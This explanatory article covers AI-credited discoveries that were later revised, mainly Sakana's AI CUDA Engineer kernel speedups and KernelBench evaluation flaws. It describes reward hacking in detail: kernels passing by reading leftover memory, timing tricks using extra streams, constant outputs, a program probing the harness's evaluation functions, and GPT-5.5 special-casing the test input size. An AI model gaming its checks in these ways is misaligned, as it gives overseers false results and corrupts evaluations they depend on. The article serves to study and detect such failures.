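# AI claims of scientific discovery that were later revised: faulty evaluations and overstated novelty

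## What a claim of machine discovery asserts, and how it can fail

Since about 2023, companies and research groups have announced a growing number of scientific and mathematical results that they credit to AI systems. Some announcements concern a single theorem, while Google DeepMind's GNoME project presented 2.2 million predicted crystals. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once, none of which had gone through peer review (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*). Several earlier claims turned out to be overstated or wrong when outsiders checked them. For example, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported false speedups for its AI CUDA Engineer, which writes programs for graphics processors. The errors differ from case to case, but the systems reach their results in more similar ways, and many of the errors result from those methods.

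### Generating, scoring and selecting

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and rewrites computer programs, works. A person supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which runs each program and gives it a numerical score. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes altered versions of some of the better programs. The evaluator scores these, the best go back to the model, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. In one example, AlphaEvolve searches for a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible but no triangles or loops of four. The score is the number of lines, minus a penalty for every forbidden shape.

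The evaluation harness is the code and procedure that run, test and score each candidate. In the search for new materials, the candidates are crystals and the score is a calculated energy. In the search for faster programs, the score is the running time. Researchers then look at the best-scoring candidates and announce a discovery.

A claim of machine discovery asserts that the result does what is claimed, that it is new, and that it matters. The evaluation harness tests only the first assertion, and only to the extent that its score measures what people care about. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, a 2026 paper that applies AlphaEvolve to three problems, leaves the mathematician to design harnesses whose scores reflect the intended mathematics and to supply the arguments that turn an experiment into a theorem. The three assertions can fail separately.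 For example, a correct proof may repeat one from fifty years ago, or it may be new but interest no one.

### Why search magnifies a small flaw

Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidates, and ten of them score above every sound candidate by exploiting flaws in the evaluation harness. The harness has erred in 1% of cases, which would be good enough for many purposes. But researchers announce the candidates with the highest scores, and here the top ten are all false.

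*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that some programs found a shortcut in CloudCast, a task that asked for a cloud scheduling algorithm. The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, while those using a shortcut typically exceeded 0.015. One of the latter searched the running software for the harness's own evaluation functions and tried to use them to test answers locally. The researchers dropped every result above 0.015. This cutoff is reasonable when researchers know roughly how good a genuine solution can be, but it would also exclude a real breakthrough that scored above it.

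Getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task is usually called reward hacking, and a particular way of doing it is called an exploit. NIST, the US standards institute, sets aside the model's intent, even though the word "hacking" suggests it. If a solution violates what the evaluator meant to measure, the measurement is invalid, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. The flaw can be simple. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluation code never checked the length of the returned list against the budget, and the search found a program that did nothing. Adding one line of code fixed this, but a second exploit later appeared in another run.

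In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of tests that the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run on AI agents. They found successes that came from cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of the logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and they give these figures as lower bounds. The 1% in the example above is therefore plausible. Hamin and Edelman distinguish gaming the grader from solution contamination, in which the system finds information that reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough.

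Repeated selection makes this worse, because high scorers become the parents of the next generation. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can take over the population. Its system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read the code of each candidate that passes, and bars suspected exploits from further breeding.

A problem's difficulty also affects how much a passed check proves, even without a ranking. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of false answers among those that pass an imperfect check as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the share of all answers that are right, ε is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ is the overall pass rate. If ε is 1% and every right answer passes, about 1% of passing answers are false when half of all answers are right, but about 91% are false when only one in a thousand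 is right. Open problems are closer to the second case, so passing the same check is much weaker evidence for a solution to an open problem than for an answer to a homework exercise.

Ordinary measurement noise can produce a milder version of the effect without an exploit. If a change makes a program 1% slower and the timing error has a standard deviation of 1%, about one measurement in six will show the program as faster. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that these measurements overstate the change by 1.53 percentage points on average, so they show a gain of about half a percent instead of a 1% loss. If 1,000 variants were all exactly as fast as the original, the same timing error would make the best one appear about 3% faster. Measuring the winner again removes most of this false gain, but it doesn't catch an exploit, which will pass the same test again.

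### What different checks establish

An exact verifier is a check that establishes a precisely stated property of the result itself, without sampling, tolerance or estimates. Examples are counting the lines in a network of 50 points and looking for triangles, or checking a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can go through every step. Most discoveries can only be checked less exactly, by a test on a sample of inputs, a simulation or an expert's judgement.

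Georgiev and colleagues used several of these on one family of problems, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction of a finite geometry. In three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, derived formulas for the sizes of the sets that AlphaEvolve had constructed. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several prime numbers, which gave them "some confidence". In one case they also had a third system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the argument was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so they checked the proof by hand.

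A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. A test harness typically runs the kernel on a sample of inputs and compares its output with that of a trusted reference program, allowing a small tolerance because the two may round differently. Other inputs remain untested, so a kernel can pass and still be wrong on them. The harness also times both programs. The speedup is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, so if the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the kernel takes 5, the speedup is 2x. A slow reference therefore raises the speedup just as a fast kernel does.

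Claims about materials usually rest on a simulation. A crystal is a small box of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction, and a crystal structure specifies which element sits at which position in that box. Whether a compound can exist depends largely on its energy, and the standard way to estimate that energy is density functional theory. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Density methods* explains that the theory is based on Walter Kohn's demonstration in 1964–65 that the density of the electrons alone determines the energy of the system. Using the density greatly reduces the computation, because it depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, while the full quantum-mechanical description needs three for each electron. A calculation starts from assumed positions of the atoms and a guess at the density, solves a set of equations for a better density, and repeats this until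 the density stops changing. One term in the equations has no known exact form, so physicists approximate it. Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, adjusts its energies for known systematic errors, but can do so only for elements with enough experimental data.

A compound's calculated energy indicates whether it is stable only when compared with the energies of the alternatives. The convex hull is the set of lowest-energy combinations of phases for given elements, and a compound on it should not decompose at absolute zero. For example, if elements A and X have formation energies of zero by definition, and a known compound AX has one of −1.0 electronvolts per atom, then a candidate A₃X is compared with a mixture of AX and A, which averages −0.5. At −0.6, the candidate is below that mixture and joins the hull. At −0.45, it is 50 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom above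 the mixture, and the calculation predicts that it will decompose into AX and A. Materials Project uses this distance as one measure of instability.

Chemists may still succeed in making a compound that lies above the hull. One reason, as *Computational Investigation of Inverse-Heusler compounds for Spintronics Applications* (2017) notes, is that the calculated energies may be wrong. The hull also includes only the phases that someone has entered, and databases disagree. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) lists the compound Ti₂Pt₈Si, which is 4.8 meV per atom below the hull in one database and 90.4 meV per atom above it in another.

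Another problem is site disorder, in which two or more elements share the same position in a crystal at random instead of each having its own. Petersen, Ren and Hippalgaonkar (2026) report in *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* that nearly half of the experimentally verified structures in the main database of inorganic crystals have some site disorder. But a standard simulation needs a definite element at every position. Peng and Zhong (2026) warn in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* that ignoring disorder in a search can lead to wrong stability rankings and wrong judgments of novelty.

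Random mixing adds entropy, which favours the disordered crystal more strongly as the temperature rises. For two elements in equal parts, ideal mixing lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per shared position (*k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature), or about 76 meV at 1,000 °C. In Sc₂PdCu, a compound of scandium, palladium and copper, half the atoms could share positions in this way, so the reduction would be 38 meV per atom, minus any energy the mixing requires. Materials Project places the ordered version only 1.3 meV per atom below the hull. When Di Gianluca and colleagues made the compound, palladium and copper did share their positions.

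Theirs was one of 34 such attempts, on compounds that public databases list on or very near the hull. Ten attempts produced a disordered structure related to the predicted one. Three compounds that were new to the literature formed an ordered structure on the hull, and a fourth compound formed a previously unreported structure slightly above it. All 34 attempts used the same method, melting in an electric arc, so a failure does not prove that a compound cannot exist. Still, the yield was low for candidates that had passed the simulation.

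### What an exact verifier leaves open

With an exact verifier most of these doubts disappear. Two do not: whether somebody specified the right property, and whether the result is new.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, does not check whether the statement being proved is the intended one. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five widely used collections of Lean problems, together with their variants, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as statements with a counterexample. One possible cause is that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning without warning. In one case the assumptions contradicted each other, which makes any conclusion provable. The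 software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let at least three supposed proofs by the system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 bypass the ordinary kernel check.

The remedy is to fix the exact statement to be proved before the proof arrives. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) recounts how a mathematician at Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture had been open since 1939, and the counterexample was found with the help of a language model. A symbolic calculation confirms it in a few seconds, and within hours other people had formalised it against a version of the conjecture registered beforehand, which left little room for dispute about what the result showed.

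### New to whom?

A result is new only relative to something, and announcements often don't say what. There are four levels of novelty: a result can be new to the system that produced it, to a chosen database, to the published literature, or to experts, who would not call it a routine variant. For example, a lentil soup with lemon may be new to the cook who invents it. It may also be missing from the cookbook on the shelf, which is a stronger claim but depends on the cookbook. It may even be missing from every published recipe, yet an experienced chef might still consider it a routine variant of a published recipe that uses lime.

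Even careful researchers can go wrong when they rely on a database to tell whether a compound has already been reported in the literature. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out known compounds mainly by using the databases' own labels. A later, more thorough search found earlier reports of three of the compounds they had made. One of these, YSnCu, was already in the standard collection of experimental structures, but Materials Project labelled its entry for the compound "theoretical".

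Mathematics has the same problem. Porto describes the habit of counting a theorem as new when it is missing from Mathlib, the shared library of Lean proofs, and objects that this test fails in two ways. It lets through trivial statements that nobody bothered to record, and it overlooks published theorems that nobody has formalised. No mechanical test exists for the top level. Xie sorts the devices in 38 groups of OpenAI's manuscripts into "new", "new combination", "incremental" and "unclear", based on AI readings, and notes that "new" means relative to the literature examined.

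### Telling the failures apart

When a candidate exploits a loophole in the evaluation harness, it gets the same high score every time until somebody closes the loophole or tests the candidate in another way. Repeating an ordinary measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, such as the error from an approximation in the energy calculation. Detecting systematic error requires an independent method.

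A rediscovery is a correct result that was already known when the system produced it. If it is presented as new, only the claim of novelty is wrong, and finding that error takes a literature search rather than a rerun. A rediscovery reported as one is not a failure. Georgiev and colleagues state that on most of their 67 problems AlphaEvolve only found the best known solution again. Rediscovery becomes a problem when the source goes unmentioned. Porto cites a trial on unpublished research problems in which language models solved several by translating an existing proof, down to its notation, without citing it.

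Fabricated data are another matter. There somebody has invented the measurements, and the question becomes one of misconduct, which is not the subject here.

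## Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer: speedups from a test that could be passed without computing

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write GPU kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. The company also released a paper and an archive of about 30,000 kernels, so outsiders could test the claim. Within about a day, they found that some of the kernels had passed Sakana's tests without performing the required computation. Four days after the announcement, Clark (2025) reported both the speedups and this problem in *Import AI 401*.

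### From PyTorch to a fast kernel

A PyTorch program describes a neural network as a series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices and then replacing every negative number with zero. By default, PyTorch runs a ready-made kernel for each operation, and each kernel reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its output back. A programmer can save time by writing one kernel that does two operations in a single pass, which is called fusion. Programmers can write such kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors, but few people are good at it. PyTorch can also fuse some operations with its built-in compiler, torch.compile. A new kernel's speed can therefore be compared with two baselines, ordinary PyTorch and compiled PyTorch, and which of them is faster depends on the task.

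*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works in four stages. First, a language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs. Second, a model translates this function into a CUDA kernel, and the harness compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's. If the kernel does not compile or the outputs differ, another model call summarises the error and the system tries again. Third, the system runs an evolutionary search for faster kernels. In each round, it gives the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and they propose four new ones, which the harness tests and times. Ten rounds give 40 kernels per task. Fourth, the system stores the working kernels and shows the models related examples when it starts a new task.

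The search can find sensible improvements that a human specialist would also try. On ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, the models fused an addition with the operation after it, for a 1.32x speedup. They then arranged the work to match the two-dimensional layout of the data and used the GPU's faster on-chip memory, which raised the speedup to 1.44x.

Sakana scored the system on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks that Anne Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025. Level 1 has 100 basic operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 larger parts of neural networks, or whole networks. Each task comes with a PyTorch program whose output is used as the correct answer and whose running time is the baseline. A kernel can easily run faster than a badly written program, and it can match a nearly constant output without computing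 much.

The speedups of 10x to 100x came from a small number of tasks. The system produced a kernel at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, and the median speedup on those was 1.52x. The paper's abstract gives this median, which leaves out the 64 tasks on which the system failed to match PyTorch. Over all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34x. The figures for the fastest kernels were also inconsistent. For a task that combines a 3D convolution, a normalisation and an average, a chart in the paper shows 128.51x for one version of the optimised kernel, while a table gives 84.67x. Different runs could explain the gap, but it was a reason to look harder at a result so far from the median.

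### The correct answer left in memory

A user on X measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, according to TechCrunch's report of 21 February, which survives in Kowatek's repost, *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's code was subtly wrong.

Sakana confirmed that its system had found what the company called a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", a phrase that Clark quotes. Detailed accounts of the exploit are scarce. According to a commenter in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of informal notes, the result of the preceding computation had slipped through the check. The way PyTorch handles memory makes this possible. Suppose the task is to add the lists (1, 2) and (3, 4):

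1. The harness runs the PyTorch reference, and the GPU stores the correct answer, (4, 6), in a block of memory.
2. The harness keeps a copy elsewhere for the comparison and releases the original block. PyTorch marks the block as free but doesn't erase it, because erasing takes time and the next program will normally overwrite it anyway.
3. The harness runs the candidate kernel. The candidate asks for a block to hold its output, and PyTorch hands it the one that has just become free, which still contains (4, 6).
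4. The candidate writes nothing and returns the block.
5. The harness finds (4, 6) in the block and accepts the kernel as correct.

Such a kernel is also very fast because it computes nothing. A kernel that computes only part of the output can pass in the same way, because the old answer fills in the rest. This can happen without any model planning it. If one of the 40 proposals has a bug that leaves some of the output unwritten, the harness will record a high speedup. In the next round, the kernel is listed among the fastest examples, which the models draw on for new proposals.

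The flaw is easy to fix once noticed. The harness can fill the free memory with meaningless values before it runs the candidate, or run the candidate before the reference.

### Sakana's reply

Sakana admitted the problem and published a statement, which the technology site Hackster later placed above its original article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers," and said its system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had since made the harness more robust and would revise the paper and its results.

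Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had cheated and that, based on preliminary results, the real gains were closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of the interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x, and the median speedup in Sakana's own paper had been in about that range from the start.

The AI researcher Shane Gu complained on X that Sakana had made a grand announcement without even an intuitive test of the results, according to Scrapbox. The criticism seems fair for the fastest kernels, because a hundredfold gain over a mature library is surprising enough to justify running a few of them by hand. Outsiders did so almost at once, which was possible only because Sakana had released the kernels.

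Press reports also overstated the claim. TechCrunch and Nikkei Asia both described a system that speeds up the training of AI models. But the February paper covers only the forward pass, in which a network turns an input into an output. Lange and colleagues had not attempted the backward pass, which training also needs to calculate how to adjust the network's parameters.

### Flawed tasks

Even with a repaired harness, some of the benchmark's tasks would still have been flawed. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's tasks. Its post is dated 14 February 2025, six days before Sakana's announcement. The February paper cites METR's use of a modified version of KernelBench, but Sakana ran its own system on all 250 tasks.

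In September 2025, the Sakana team published results from a newer version of the system in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The average speedup on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2 was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when the team excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Some kernels on the contaminated tasks had fake speedups of 50x to 120x, and the two examples in the paper did not need leftover memory.

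One of them multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary matrix. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except along its main diagonal, so the multiplication only scales each row of the other matrix. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, this takes *n*² multiplications. KernelBench's reference program treats the diagonal matrix as a full one and does *n*³ multiplications, most of them by zero. The system's kernel scaled the rows directly and ran 51 times faster than the reference. The kernel is correct and the speedup is real, but a PyTorch user could avoid the same waste by changing one line, without writing a kernel.

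The other task ends in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Earlier steps have already reduced each list to a single number, so the softmax returns 1 for every input. The system's kernel contains code for the convolution at the start of the task but discards the result and writes the constant, and a comment in the code explains why this works. Its speedup was 124x.

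In the Nvidia paper *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar KernelBench task whose output is always zero. They accept that a kernel that just writes zeros is arguably a valid optimisation of that program, but they exclude the task because the benchmark was not meant to produce such a kernel. Excluding it seems right. The kernel's output is correct, unlike that of a kernel that returns leftover memory, but nobody needs a fast way to compute a constant, and the speedup doesn't show how well the system would do on a real convolution.

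Lange and colleagues used several filters to find contaminated tasks. They removed a task if all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding errors can then be large relative to the correct values. On such a task, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass if the harness tolerates errors of 0.01. They also removed tasks whose output barely changed with the input or was nearly uniform, and they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to identify inefficient reference programs. Their lists contain almost 90 of the 200 tasks, about twice as many as METR had found in the whole benchmark, and most were listed only because the language model judged their reference programs inefficient. Another reviewer might have excluded different tasks and calculated a somewhat different average.

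The average is also sensitive to a few extreme values. If 3.13x is an ordinary mean over 200 tasks, the 124x kernel contributes about 0.6 to it and the 51x kernel another 0.26. These two kernels would have had little effect on a median.

The February paper highlights eight kernels from Levels 1 and 2 among its best results, and six of them belong to tasks that the team later excluded.

| Task | Speedup over ordinary PyTorch, February 2025 | Reason for exclusion, September 2025 |
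|---|---|---|
| 3D convolution, normalisation, average | 84.67x | output barely depends on the input |
| 3D transposed convolution, average, softmax | 84.01x | output barely depends on the input; inefficient reference |
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 56.76x | inefficient reference |
| Matrix multiplication followed by sums and averages | 21.08x | inefficient reference |
| Layer normalisation | 7.84x | not excluded |
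| Matrix multiplication, dropout, average, softmax | 7.21x | output barely depends on the input; inefficient reference |
| Cosine similarity loss | 7.0x | output barely depends on the input |
| Cross-entropy loss | 5.16x | not excluded |

All the highlighted speedups above 10x were on excluded tasks. Of the two remaining kernels, the one for layer normalisation ran at 0.69x the speed of compiled PyTorch. Only the cross-entropy kernel beat both baselines on a task the team still considered sound.

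### A harder test

Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark, robust-kbench. KernelBench tests each kernel on one input configuration, so a kernel can rely on a particular size or pattern. Robust-kbench varies the input sizes, the network's starting parameters and the random numbers, and a kernel must pass every test within a tolerance of 0.00001. It times each kernel by averaging 2,000 runs after 25 warm-up runs, and the team compared several timing methods. The tasks come from networks that people use, including ResNet-18 and Meta's Llama language model, and some cover the backward pass.

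The search also now uses three language models to check each proposed kernel before it runs on a GPU, one for compilation errors, one for memory errors and one for numerical errors. On the sets of 30 kernels that the team used to tune the models' instructions, the checks were correct 73% to 82% of the time, which is too unreliable for a final verdict but good enough to save GPU time. With these checks, the share of valid kernels among those tested on hardware rose from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward passes.

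Under these conditions, the team reports speedups of up to 2.5x for forward passes, although an appendix table lists a few higher figures. The gains for backward passes were smaller, at best 1.2x on the GPU used for the search. A kernel for one block of ResNet reached 2.49x, while one for a large part of Llama only matched PyTorch, at 1.00x.

The speedups still depended heavily on the baseline. The highest figure in the appendix is 12.52x, for layer normalisation, against ordinary PyTorch. An engineer deciding whether to use the kernel would care about the comparison with compiled PyTorch, which a user can get by calling torch.compile. Against that baseline, the same kernel scored 0.18x, so it took more than five times as long.

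### Checking the archive again

The September results came from a newer system, so they don't show how many of the February kernels were sound. Hari and colleagues checked this in March 2026 to compare their own system with Sakana's. They chose 59 KernelBench tasks that matter for current language models and took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each from Sakana's archive. They then used a language model to review the code. If it found that a kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch's own library functions, they rejected that kernel and moved on to the next fastest.

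Two of the 59 tasks had no correct kernel in the archive, and for another five the reviewer rejected every candidate. That left 52 accepted kernels, 24 of them with minor faults. The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x. In a geometric mean, a kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it cancel out, so a few very large speedups raise it less than they would an ordinary average.

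The reviewer went through 450 candidates to find those 52, but this high rejection rate may overstate the problem. The archive holds about 70 supposedly correct kernels per task on average, so the five tasks without an acceptable kernel could account for most of the rejections. Some rejected kernels were correct and failed only because they used library functions where the researchers wanted new code.

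The 1.13x figure is an estimate and could be too high or too low. Hari and colleagues relied on Sakana's recorded speedups instead of rerunning the kernels, and the language model they used to check the code may have missed exploits or flagged some that weren't there. Their 59 tasks are also a selection. Still, 1.13x is much closer to the 1.34x median that Sakana reported for all 250 tasks than to 10x.

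Such checks are still needed with newer models. In one of Hari and colleagues' own setups, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a geometric mean speedup of 2.85x after they removed suspect kernels, and 5.34x when they left in those their reviewer flagged for gaming. Once an agent found a shortcut, it tended to keep using it in later attempts. When the researchers told a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, not to game the test, the number of flagged attempts fell in two of four setups but rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

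As one safeguard that doesn't require reading the code, the researchers estimate the shortest time the GPU could take to do the task, based on how much arithmetic it has to do and how much data it has to move. For example, if a GPU can move 3 terabytes per second and a task involves moving 3 gigabytes, no kernel that does all the work can finish in less than a millisecond. The researchers flag any kernel that beats the limit by more than 10%. This check would catch a kernel that returns a large block of leftover memory almost instantly. It rarely caught anything in their experiments, though, because most kernels that skipped part of the work were still slower than the limit.

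### What survived

The claim of kernels 10 to 100 times faster overstated what the system can do, but the underlying method works. Language models can translate PyTorch code into working CUDA kernels, and a search guided by measured running times can make many of them faster than ordinary PyTorch. On the KernelBench tasks that Sakana's team still considered sound, the average gain was about 50%.

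Some of these gains depended on the input size and the GPU. When Lange and colleagues tested their kernels on input sizes that the search had not used, the ResNet kernel kept its advantage, but the kernels for layer normalisation and a simple network layer lost some of theirs. One backward-pass kernel ran at 1.19 times the baseline speed on the H100, the data-centre GPU used for the search, but at 0.87 times the baseline speed on the RTX 4090, a consumer card.

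For each kernel, the search costs about $5 in model fees and takes less than two hours on four GPUs. A company that runs the same operation millions of times a day on the same hardware would soon recover that cost from a 20% speedup. Someone whose inputs or hardware change often would have to repeat the search, or at least the measurements, after each change.

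## Kernel benchmarks in 2026: slow baselines and narrow test inputs

Closing the loophole in Sakana's harness was easy, but it did not make reported speedups reliable. *KernelBench-Verified*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford, tested seven language models on KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana had used. The kernels ran on Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. Under the usual rules, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43x. With a faster baseline and more varied test inputs, this fell to 0.88x, meaning that its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The other six models did worse.

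### Earlier repairs

By then, KernelBench's creators had repaired it once. On an H100 GPU, dozens of the easier tasks took only microseconds. Every kernel takes some time to start, whatever it computes, and on such short tasks this startup time can hide the difference between a good kernel and a bad one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the tasks so that each would take PyTorch between 1 and 15 milliseconds. ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

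The lab also reviewed the 43 tasks that METR's quality filters had removed, many of them because the output hardly depended on the input. It patched most of the faulty ones and replaced those it found no way to fix. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, three tasks still always return zero. One of them lowers every positive number to zero and later raises every negative number to zero. GPT-5.5's kernels for the three tasks just returned zeros, which gave speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. The researchers dropped these tasks, leaving 247.

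KernelBench's timer also missed some of the work. A GPU can work through several queues, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one, so work on any other stream was left out of the measured time. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels by rewarding it for speed. In the first attempt, 82 of the 250 kernels moved work to extra streams, producing an entirely artificial overall speedup of 18x. That is close to the 17.7x average in the paper's original abstract, which is still on the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*.

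On the same page, an outside user reported that several people had tested the kernels independently and found severe errors in the measurements. The user had tested five random tasks and, after correcting the errors, measured speedups below 1.5x. The team replied that it had fixed the timing and added comparisons with PyTorch's compiler. The current version of the paper reports an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. It opens with a 64x speedup on multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which Sakana's team had excluded.

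The user also complained that some of the optimised programs turned on fast settings that PyTorch already offers, while the baseline ran without them. According to the user, such settings usually explained speedups of up to about 3x. The team's reply did not address this complaint.

### A baseline with the fast mode off

One of these settings, a mode called TF32, accounts for most of the drop in *KernelBench-Verified*. Recent Nvidia GPUs contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices quickly. In TF32 mode, the GPU rounds ordinary 32-bit numbers to fewer digits so that the Tensor Cores can multiply them. This makes large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster, and neural networks lose almost no accuracy. A PyTorch user can turn on TF32 with one line of code, but it is off in KernelBench's baseline.

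If a multiplication takes 8 milliseconds without TF32 and 2 milliseconds with it, a kernel that uses TF32 and takes 2.5 milliseconds has a speedup of 3.2x over the first baseline and 0.8x over the second. The kernel would look like a success on KernelBench, although enabling TF32 without the kernel would be faster.

To separate the effects of the baseline and the test inputs, Zhang and colleagues scored the kernels with each change alone and with both. On Level 2, where most tasks combine a multiplication or convolution with simpler operations, TF32 alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and adding the new inputs lowered it to 0.85x. TF32 matters less on Level 1, where many tasks involve no matrix multiplication. There, the new inputs alone cut the average from 1.37x to 1.17x, and adding TF32 lowered it to 0.90x.

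Counting the affected tasks gives the same split. The faster baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 tasks, 37 of them in Level 2. The new inputs exposed an incorrect kernel on 35 tasks, 26 of them in Level 1. Only six tasks are in both groups.

The new baseline may overcorrect. Zhang and colleagues replaced PyTorch's running time with a new one but kept the existing harness, and they concede that this penalises kernels that leave the multiplication to Nvidia's own library. On one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5's kernel used that library for the multiplication and fused the four operations that follow, but it reached only 0.21x the baseline's speed. The researchers estimate that those four operations take 0.15 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds, and the same approach worked well in another number format. The slowdown therefore probably came from the multiplication,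 most likely because only the baseline had TF32 on. A developer who turned TF32 on for both programs would get more than 0.21x.

The other format was BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for AI models. PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, so the baseline already runs in its fast mode. In BF16, five of the seven models beat PyTorch on average on Level 2.

| Model | Average speedup, all tasks | Tasks on which it beat PyTorch | Average speedup, Level 2 | Average speedup, Level 2 in BF16 |
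|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88x | 53.0% | 0.85x | 1.63x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80x | 51.4% | 0.73x | 1.24x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61x | 39.7% | 0.57x | 1.08x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60x | 42.1% | 0.62x | 0.98x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57x | 40.5% | 0.60x | 0.81x |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48x | 42.9% | 0.65x | 1.19x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47x | 40.9% | 0.62x | 1.10x |

Part of the gain comes from fusion, which saves trips to memory. Those savings matter more in BF16 because Tensor Cores multiply BF16 numbers twice as fast as TF32 numbers, while data moves to and from memory at the same rate. The models also made more mistakes in BF16. GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks, compared with 99.0% in the 32-bit test. The averages count only solved tasks.

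### Inputs that were never negative

KernelBench tested the kernels on random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so on these inputs the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the test. The speedup was 374x, the highest in the evaluation.

For any other size, the program ran a real ReLU kernel, so it would have passed a test that varies the input size, as Sakana's later benchmark does. Zhang and colleagues consider the shortcut deliberate because the size check has no other purpose. The shortcut was easy to find because the standard prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, which reveals their size and range. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab says its repaired version uses normally distributed inputs by default. About half of those would be negative and would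 have exposed the program, but the ReLU task in *KernelBench-Verified* draws its inputs from 0 to 1.

The new tests keep the size fixed and change the values. A kernel has to give the right answer on four versions of the input:

- the original numbers;
- the numbers multiplied by 3, which can reveal overflow and accumulated rounding errors;
- the numbers multiplied by 0.01, which can reveal errors close to zero;
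- the numbers multiplied by −1, which reveals shortcuts that work only for positive inputs.

The last version caught the most failures, including the ReLU program. The two scaled versions mainly caught unintentional numerical mistakes. For example, one of GPT-5.5's kernels computed the variance of a set of numbers as the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The formula is mathematically correct, but a computer stores both terms with rounding errors, and when the terms are large and nearly equal, their difference can be mostly error. The kernel was accurate to within 0.0001 on the original numbers but off by up to 0.236 when they were three times as large.

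### The fast kernels that passed

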